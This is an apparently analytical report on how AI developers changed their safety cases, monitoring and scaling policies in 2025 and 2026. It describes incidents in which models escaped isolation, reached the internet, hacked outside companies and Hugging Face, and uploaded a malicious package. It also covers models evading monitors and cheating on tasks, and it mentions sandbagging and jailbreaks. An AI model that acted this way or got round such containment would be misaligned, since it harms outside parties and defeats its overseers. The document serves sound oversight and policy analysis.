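Asking a chatbot a question is trivial compared with breaking into another company, so this was a strong response to a near miss. It was also sensible, because the agent had reached the live internet, and what it did there depended on the task it happened to be doing.

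### What a safety case for training has to show

OpenAI already had a safety case for the September run. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. In the incident, the model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Because the argument was written down, staff could see which part had failed and which other runs depended on it. But a safety case also has to show that someone can stop the run in time, because detection alone is not enough.

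*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries and defines them in terms of deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applied them to the development of AI systems, in which it included training.

It is harder to show that training is safe because training changes the system. The developer has to use evidence from the current version of the model and from smaller runs to show that a future version will be safe enough to keep training. Evidence that was valid at the start of a run may be out of date by the middle.

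On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published draft guidelines for such safety cases. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the three technical claims that the argument should support before a reinforcement learning run starts or continues:

- **Alignment:** The training is unlikely to produce harmful tendencies. The evidence includes automated and human reviews of the training data, better graders, and a search for tasks that the model could pass by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.
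- **Containment:** The model can't reach systems it has no permission to use. The evidence comes from several layers of protection and continual attempts to break them. The team also has to keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** Staff will notice misbehaviour and respond to it. The monitor has to catch a high share of the known kinds, and the run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

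Under the guidelines, a second person also writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the safety case and assessing the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, any one of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for responding to incidents, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews.

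If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, the company must start a prepared plan to pause all affected runs. After a serious incident, it must run experiments to look for the root cause, tell any affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish its conclusions when the investigation ends. These provisions cover much of what METR had requested in July, but they don't guarantee that independent researchers will investigate.

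The individual veto is probably the strongest of these rules, since one leader with doubts can stop a run that all the others want. Yet everyone with a veto works for a company that needs the run to succeed. The guidelines partly address this by letting internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, see the case and by requiring that auditors get enough access to check it.

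#### Where OpenAI's own cases fall short

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. An engineer arguing that an aircraft is safe can rely on measurements of parts whose behaviour changes little between flights, but a training team changes the model's behaviour on purpose and can't predict all the changes.

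The long-running model's failures were new to OpenAI, so a monitor that caught every known kind of misbehaviour might still have missed them. The claim about alignment is even weaker, because OpenAI stated in its November rules that, given the current state of research, it could not rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. A safety case for training therefore has to rest mostly on containment and monitoring, and OpenAI's containment failed twice in three months.

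OpenAI described the guidelines as early ones that it was still putting into practice.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the next change on 23 October. OpenAI's most advanced models would no longer have any internet access during training. On 18 November, OpenAI set out how its safeguards change as a model moves towards release:

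| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and other use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

A model has to pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. In mid-2024, the comparable decision for a product came once, at release.

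The move from research to staff use may now be the most important of these decisions. According to 日本時事新聞, the model then gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before the move, the model must go through tests of alignment and monitorability. Some check for specific failures, such as getting around security limits, and others replay past sessions from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to measure how the new model tends to behave. As a rule, staff who use Codex must also turn on an automatic reviewer that sends risky actions back to them.

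OpenAI relies more on alignment at this stage, even though it has just said that alignment can't yet prevent harm alone. Monitoring therefore has to catch what alignment doesn't prevent, and newer models are becoming harder to monitor. The review is still better than letting staff use a model first and testing it properly only before release, but passing it shouldn't give anyone great confidence that a model is safe.

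In September, OpenAI also addressed the slow stop. Research staff can now use a central system to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, even if the researcher didn't build in a way to stop it. If that system fails, output from the most advanced models in research also stops. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem. If detection took 15 minutes again, the agent would still have most of that time to act.

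### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

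In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned despite the mistake, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, which don't include the attack during the UK AI Security Institute's test, where investigators found that Mythos 5 often used the same kind of bad reasoning.

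This assessment is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's response to OpenAI's first pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 19 August 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic may have meant behaviour during training, since its four incidents happened in tests. But The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic had also described agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

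Meta's case had a similar cause to Anthropic's. A Meta model in development hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Representative Lieu's office, 2026). Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that three companies were affected.

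At OpenAI, models defeated controls that staff had put in place, so the company needed stronger ones. The mistakes in the Anthropic and Meta cases were more ordinary, and checking the connection before the test might have prevented the harm. Meta's case also shows that a developer can't rely on controls over its own computers when someone else does the testing. More independent testing is desirable for other reasons, but outside testers will need isolation as good as the developers' own.

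The public cases can't show which company has the safest models, because developers choose what to disclose, and one that investigates carefully may look worse than one that doesn't. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so the cases in the news are only a small part of the total. OpenAI has since adopted a policy that lets any employee propose an incident for publication, with the Safety Advisory Group settling disagreements. In one case OpenAI published, a model in training took data from a government statistics site without authorisation.

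### Learning from limited deployment

OpenAI concluded from its experience with the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. In its view, a company should therefore let a few people use a new model under close monitoring, find the failures that its tests missed, and fix them before giving more people access.

A good statistical argument supports this. Suppose a model causes a serious breach in one session out of 10,000. A developer that runs 1,000 test sessions has only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one breach (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If staff then use the model for 50,000 sessions, they should expect about five breaches. Real work is also more varied than tests and gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

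But those five breaches may harm people outside the company. The strongest objection to OpenAI's account is that it repeatedly added controls after the harm was done. It began monitoring whole sessions after a model published work without permission. It extended monitoring to all tests with tools after its models attacked Hugging Face, and it cut off internet access completely only after another agent got online.

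OpenAI can fairly reply that some of this criticism relies on hindsight, since earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier and weaker isolation had seemed adequate. Stronger isolation is expensive, and some training tasks use web searches. The long-running model did little lasting damage, and OpenAI found the problem while only a limited group had access.

The Hugging Face incident is much harder to defend on these grounds. It happened during a test, before any decision about deployment, so the benefits of gradual deployment don't justify it. Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part. The danger was foreseeable, because Anthropic had listed a model escaping during internal use among its concerns in 2023. Isolating a system that is trying to hack things is also a basic precaution.

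Limited deployment is still worthwhile if a failure can't easily reach outsiders and staff can stop the model quickly. In July, OpenAI couldn't guarantee isolation, and in September it couldn't guarantee a quick stop. Its November rules address both problems for research, but staff use remains more exposed because a model needs access to real systems to do real work.

Learning from failures also depends on noticing them while they are still small. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, since OpenAI had another warning within three months, the September breach. But the UK institute's tests suggest that recent models more often get past a monitor that sees only their actions. If that continues, a developer that relies on incidents to find weaknesses in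 its controls will miss more of those incidents.

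## How the scaling policies were rewritten

OpenAI announced its new controls on training in posts on its website. Its scaling policy, last revised in April 2025, required few of them. Scaling policies were supposed to decide on such controls in advance. A company promises what it will do if a model becomes dangerous, before it has a dangerous model and a reason to release it. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky called these promises if-then commitments.

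OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their scaling policies since the first reasoning models appeared, and some of their best-known promises are gone. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments through the revisions at seven companies, so readers can compare what the developers changed with what they told the public.

### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI replaced its December 2023 framework in April 2025. These are the main differences:

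| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Medium risk or lower with safeguards in place | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
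| Condition for further development | High risk or lower with safeguards in place | For a Critical model, a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results, and continued access for researchers and governments | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available |

OpenAI linked some of its policy changes to the new kinds of model. It expected to soon have systems that were "increasingly agentic" and could do new science. Until then it had relied on its models being too weak to cause severe harm, but now it would need safeguards that worked. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced automated tests to keep up with the faster releases that reasoning made possible, along with slower expert studies to check that the tests measured the right things.

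Other changes came from experience. OpenAI dropped the two lower levels because they had played no practical part in its work. It also stopped rerunning capability tests on models with their safeguards switched on. Under the 2023 rules, a high-risk model could be rated medium if it did badly on such a test. But a model does badly whenever it refuses to answer, and a refusal is little evidence of what happens once someone jailbreaks the model. OpenAI called the method flawed and now assesses each safeguard separately, which is an improvement.

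But the new condition for release is vague, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model meets it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from the time, praised the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. Cybersecurity was the only category in which reaching the High level required safeguards against a misaligned model during large-scale internal use.

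OpenAI also changed several thresholds, making some easier to reach and others harder. In 2023, a model could be rated critical in cybersecurity for building working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 version lowered this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra's attacks on one browser and one operating system arguably fit the new wording, but could hardly have fit the old. In biology, OpenAI narrowed the criterion. A model that helped an expert develop any new biological threat used to be high risk. Now the threat has to be highly dangerous, and a model that helps an expert develop one is rated Critical.

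#### Persuasion and the research categories

Persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI had rated GPT-4o above low risk. OpenAI removed the category from its framework in 2025 because it had decided to track only risks of severe harm, not because of reasoning models, agents or competitors. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk also had to be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not qualify, and said it would address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

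Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but he did not think it could cope with OpenAI's old critical level, which described content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. His objection is strongest at that level, since a model with this ability could presumably cause harm on the scale OpenAI had in mind.

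In May 2026, OpenAI brought back a related risk, harmful manipulation, in its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties. OpenAI still bases its own decisions about the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI also created five research categories, for abilities that it wanted to study but did not yet consider ready for thresholds:

- long-range autonomy, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack without human direction
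- sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or models that oversee it
- nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI can't study fully without access to classified information

Most of these are dangers of agents, so the list shows that OpenAI anticipated the problem. But OpenAI also lowered the status of some of them. Under the 2023 version, a model that could survive and replicate in the wild with little instruction would have been rated critical, and OpenAI could not have developed it further without strong safeguards. The 2025 version sets no threshold for the same ability. OpenAI said its account of how the harm would happen was not mature enough. Fifteen months later, its models broke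 out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face without being told to, which combined the first and fourth items on the list.

### The rewrite that OpenAI has not finished

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after its first warning about Astra, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had still not updated the framework two weeks later, when it designated Astra as its first Critical model under the April 2025 version.

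In late September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify" the safety cases it wants for training runs. In November, it published its rules for research, staff use and release as a separate statement. OpenAI appears not to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026.

OpenAI linked this rewrite to agents more directly than it had the last one. It named the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as the two developments behind its changes, though it denied that it was reacting only to the break-in. It said that it needed a broader approach than the current framework, and that the new version should also reflect the environments in which future models operate.

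It is debatable whether OpenAI kept the promise in its 2025 framework to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the work and set out stronger safeguards for Astra when it announced the designation. The framework did not require it to include those safeguards in the framework itself. But a policy loses much of its benefit when the company writes the standard in the same few weeks as it decides to release, because it already knows which model has to meet that standard.

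### Anthropic removes the promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell short. It first softened this promise in October 2024, in version 2.0 of its scaling policy. If a model needed the third level of safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them immediately, the company would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve simpler temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

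Some firm promises stayed in Anthropic's policy until version 2.2. For example, Anthropic promised to monitor each model during pre-training. If the model became as capable as one that required the third level of security, Anthropic would stop training it until that security was in place. As a last resort, it would delete a model's weights.

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed both promises. Anthropic gave three reasons:

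1. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. The biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low, or that it was high, and this uncertainty gave Anthropic a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.
2. Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that they would help with the hardest safeguards by the time those became necessary, but policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
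3. One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, which found that stopping the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause came from experience and competition. It also noted that models had been chat interfaces when it wrote the first policy and could now use computers and take many steps by themselves, but it gave this as an example of how quickly risks change, not as a reason for dropping the pause.

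Anthropic also said the old policy had some successes. The need to comply had pushed it to build better classifiers against biological and chemical weapons, it said, and the third level of safeguards had proved affordable. To try to preserve that pressure, it published a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly. One early goal was to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders.

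The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes risk reports on a fixed schedule, and they must address any gap between the two. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. None of Anthropic's models required such a review when version 3.0 came out, though the company was already piloting them.

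#### From 3.0 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes since the previous report. These include new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and changes to redactions and to how the reports are reviewed.

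The same report shows that Anthropic has moved far from simple thresholds. For misalignment, it builds an argument from eight main claims and grades most of them in words. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. If they do, it thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. This gives readers much more information than a statement that a model is below the next level. But no particular grade obliges Anthropic to stop, so the argument can weaken from one report to the next without any automatic consequence.

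Some evidence suggests that the roadmap affects what the company does. Anthropic had aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat the combined results of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It tested an automated system against bounties it had run between April and September. This is a good result for a non-binding target, although Anthropic chose the target, thought from the start that it could probably reach it, and judged its own success.

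### Google adds new risks and loses some numbers

Google's first framework left the risk of AI acting against people to later versions. Version 2, in February 2025, added deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control. Google tied this risk closely to reasoning and proposed, as a first safeguard, an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. Version 3, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation, a risk close to persuasion, which OpenAI had stopped tracking five months earlier.

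Other parts of version 3 became less exact. Google had defined one threshold for AI research as a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. Version 3 defines it as a model that "has been used" to speed up progress from "historical rates". Zhu draws attention to the missing number. The removal of "can" may matter more, because a model now reaches the threshold only after it has accelerated research, which is too late for a warning. If progress keeps getting faster, the recent fast years will also become part of the historical rate, raising the baseline. OpenAI avoided this by measuring its thresholds for self-improvement against progress in 2024.

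Google also loosened its procedures. It had promised to update safety cases through red-teaming, but now says it may update them if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". The new wording may simply let Google reorganise without revising the policy, but outsiders can no longer tell who is responsible.

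Version 3.1, from April 2026, instead mostly strengthened Google's commitments. It added the Tracked Capability Levels, including levels for stealth and situational awareness, capabilities that are most dangerous in an agent. Zhu counted ten commitments that Google strengthened, six that it weakened and eleven that it added.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's earlier policy barred it from releasing a model that it rated high risk, meaning one that gave significant help towards a catastrophe. The 2026 version allows release if Meta has strong evidence that safeguards would withstand attacks and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta recorded the change in its changelog without mentioning reasoning, agents or competitors. This brings Meta close to OpenAI's position, since both companies now release dangerous models if they judge the safeguards sufficient.

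xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, explained none of its four revisions, so there are no stated reasons to assess. In August 2025 it replaced its promise of external red-teaming for its safeguards. In June 2026 it dropped a numerical limit, under which it would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. That limit was so lax that losing it may not have made anyone less safe. But the new text refers only to "a margin of security", and an outsider can't check whether a model has one.

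### Clauses about competitors

All three leading developers now allow for what their competitors do, but in different ways.

Under OpenAI's clause, the company may lower its safeguard requirements for a kind of ability if another company releases a model with High or Critical ability of that kind and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's.

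Version 3 of Google's policy lets the company consider how much risk its model would add to the risk competitors' models already create. Anthropic will delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The argument for such clauses is reasonable, but they can increase the danger if every developer relies on them. If anyone can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, another company's strict safeguards inconvenience its own users and prevent little harm. But five developers could each conclude that their model adds little to the danger the other four have already created. Each may be right, and the total danger may still be much greater than if all five had kept their safeguards.

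OpenAI's conditions guard against the worst case, because it must keep its safeguards stronger than those of the company it is responding to and publicly admit that it is lowering them. Even so, the least careful developer would largely determine how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards. Anthropic's promise to delay will rarely apply, because it depends on clear evidence that no other developer is close, and several companies release leading models within months of one another.

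### How much the developers announced

Developers usually publish some explanation when they revise a policy, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, wanted to know how much of a revision a reader would learn from that explanation alone. The study covers twelve revisions by seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Korean company Naver. It works as follows:

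1. Zhu listed every commitment in the older version, from things the company "must" do to things it "may" do.
2. Each commitment was matched to its counterpart in the newer version, if it had one, and any new commitments were added to the list. This produced the 710 entries.
3. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result.
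4. Each material change was then compared with the company's own account. It was announced if the account made clear what had changed and in which direction, partially announced if the account only pointed to the general area, and silent if it did neither.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. In its strict form, it also counts partial announcements as silent:

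strict silent revision rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0. Its account announced 28, partially announced 31 and left out 27, so the strict rate is:

(27 + 31) / 86 ≈ 67%

The lenient form counts only the 27 silent changes, which gives 31%. The results for the main developers are:

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
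|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

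Across the eight revisions that came with an explanation, the strict rate was 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) and the lenient rate was 30%. Long explanations did not help much. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long but left out that the company had stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI listed twelve changes in 2025 but did not include that it had dropped its commitment to continued research and government access.

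#### What the 75% figure leaves out

Zhu also found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. This figure is a share of changes and doesn't measure how much weaker the policies became overall. It excludes 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share to about 48%. It also gives every commitment equal weight, although Anthropic's promise to pause mattered far more than most of the others. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, the study counted it as weaker. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

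Companies seemed less open about the changes that made them look worse. On the strict measure, 70% of weakened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to omit a weakening entirely as a strengthening, but more likely to describe a weakening vaguely.

The finding therefore depends on the line between a clear announcement and a vague one, which is also where the coding is least reliable. Zhu designed the coding rules, a Claude model made the first pass through all 710 entries, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. Every later check also used Claude models, so no other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample, their agreement with the final codes on how clearly a company had announced a change was about 0.6 on a standard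 scale where 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The study also used Claude to assess Anthropic, the company that makes it.

Rechecking an earlier round of coding reduced the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate falls to 49% if whole sections of a policy are counted instead of single commitments. It is fairly safe to conclude that companies fail to explain a large share of their changes clearly, but the exact percentages and the difference between good and bad news are much less certain. Zhu does not claim that companies hid anything on purpose, and the people who write these accounts may just be most interested in what is new.

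### Whether weaker promises are more honest

The argument against the rewrites is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as its models were approaching the levels where it might have applied. On this view, a company isn't bound by a commitment it can withdraw whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient.

Anthropic argues that leaving a promise it couldn't honour in the policy would have been worse than changing it. It could have made compliance easy by defining the higher safety levels loosely, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It preferred to state openly which measures it could take alone and which would require the whole industry. Another argument for the change is that if crossing a threshold forces a company to stop, its staff have a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it, and ambiguous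 tests make that decision easy. A company that only has to describe the risk can be more candid about it.

The defence is weaker for the pause than for the safeguards. Anthropic may well be unable to protect its weights from the best state attackers, but it can always stop training. It originally promised to pause until it had the safeguards, so the promise already covered the case in which they were out of reach. Keeping that promise might have meant stopping for years while other companies continued. That is a serious objection to pausing, particularly if those companies are less careful, but pausing would still have been possible. This is consistent with the clause about having a lead, in which Anthropic still promises to delay when doing so would not give someone else the advantage.

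OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 is some evidence that a firmer promise can work, because the company's framework still required a halt at the Critical level. But the Hugging Face break-in had already given OpenAI good reason to slow down, so the promise doesn't fully explain the pause. The pause was also short, and OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. Still, a written rule requiring a halt probably made it harder for OpenAI to carry on as usual than a risk report would have.

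How much the loss matters also depends on how difficult AI safety is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, argues that the company looks good if the problems are hard but its methods can solve them, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they can't. Public goals and candid reports may be enough to keep a well-meaning company improving in the first case. In the second, somebody has to be willing to stop, and a plan that makes stopping depend on a clear lead over every competitor offers little protection.

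Honesty is a good defence of the changes that Anthropic explained, including the end of the unilateral pause, which it explained at length. That defence doesn't cover the 27 changes that its account left out. Anthropic did not publish a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked, for version 3.0. It could easily fix the omission by publishing one, as it has for each revision since.

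## How quickly each developer adapted

Whether Google or OpenAI adapted faster depends on the part of the safety process. Google revised its scaling policy less than seven weeks after releasing its first reasoning model, while OpenAI took seven months. But OpenAI published a system card on the day it released its first reasoning model, and Google didn't publish one for any of its reasoning models until almost four months after releasing the first.

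### Counting the days

One way to measure a developer's delay is to count the days from its first reasoning model or agent to its first matching system card, test or policy change:

delay = date of first matching change − date of first release

A change matches if it deals with something the new kind of model does, such as writing out its reasoning or using tools. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and its revised Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Adding the days left in September, the six full months and the days in April gives:

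18 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 28 + 31 + 15 = 215 days

OpenAI dropped the compute multiple from its framework and gave advances in reasoning as a reason. Its system card changed at once, since the card for o1-preview already included the monitor that searches the chain of thought for deception.

The table below gives the same count for six developers, starting from each one's first publicly available reasoning model. A policy change counts only if the company linked it to reasoning or agents.

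| Developer | First reasoning model | First safety report on a reasoning model | First matching policy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Same day (0 days) | 15 April 2025 (215 days) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 19 December 2024 | 16 April 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Pro (118 days) | 4 February 2025 (47 days) |
| DeepSeek | R1, 20 January 2025 | 17 September 2025 (240 days) | None by 3 June 2026 (at least 499 days) |
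| xAI | Grok 3, 17 February 2025 | 20 August 2025, for Grok 4 (184 days) | Gap: revisions not explained |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | Same day (0 days) | February 2026 (about a year), a loose match |
| Meta | Gap: no clear starting point | Gap | Gap: reasons for revision not given |

Meta published its first framework in February 2025, before its main reasoning models existed, and its changelog for the 2026 version mentions neither reasoning nor agents. xAI has said nothing about its revisions, so outsiders can't tell whether reasoning models prompted any of them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the old compute trigger with regular reports, but this change is only loosely linked to agents, which the policy mentioned only as an example of how quickly risks change.

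The figures also depend on where the count starts. OpenAI's count starts from a preview, so DeepSeek's arguably should too. DeepSeek offered a preview of R1 on its website on 20 November 2024, and counting from that date would raise its figure from 240 days to 301. Differences of a few weeks between companies therefore mean little, but the choice of dates can't explain the difference between zero and several months.

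### Late and missing reports

OpenAI released deep research, its web-browsing agent, on 2 February 2025 and published the system card 23 days later, on 25 February. At launch, only subscribers to OpenAI's most expensive plan could use the agent, and the card came out as OpenAI extended access to cheaper plans. Restricting access this way exposes fewer people to an undocumented product but does little to stop a determined attacker, who can pay for the subscription.

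OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released to software developers on 14 April 2025. It explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This explanation has some merit, because GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model and OpenAI released the more capable o3 with a full card two days later. But readers had to trust OpenAI's judgement that GPT-4.1 added no new risks without seeing the evidence. A month later, OpenAI published some of the model's safety results on a web page.

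OpenAI has since published cards for its main models, including Astra in September 2026. Its longest outstanding delay is in rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it apparently still hasn't finished.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page model card 22 days later. Google explained that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But by the end of March, anyone with a free account could use the model, so many people could misuse it even though it was still labelled experimental.

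Google had improved its reporting by November 2025, when it published two safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro. It has since disclosed the decline in Gemini 4 Argon's monitorability.

#### Grok 4 and the thresholds that disappeared

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, 42 days later. It gave no public reason for the wait. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but for those six weeks outsiders had no results to examine.

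The delay also broke a promise, because xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The paper also found that xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cybersecurity, and that xAI removed the thresholds from the final version in August.

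In this respect, xAI's final policy was weaker than its draft. A simple count of days would still make it look like progress, because it replaced the draft about six months after xAI released its first reasoning model. The same problem affects the whole table, since Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

xAI has continued to release models and revise its policy, most recently in June 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, list Grok 4.5 among that summer's new models, under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI. They also list Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

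### DeepSeek's safety report on R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper on how it trained the model but no safety evaluation. By 2 February, Dyos (2025) had reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* that outside researchers had got past the model's safeguards every time they tried.

DeepSeek's own evaluation came out on 17 September, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. DeepSeek appears not to have explained the delay, but peer review seems to have helped end it, since *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper* reports that the company added safety details in response to reviewers' comments. By then, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, according to the Scientific American version of the article.

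DeepSeek did some safety work before releasing R1. The revised preprint, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used this model to score R1's reasoning as well as its answers for harmful content, a kind of training OpenAI tries to avoid. But at least part of the published evaluation was done after the release, because it compares R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month later.

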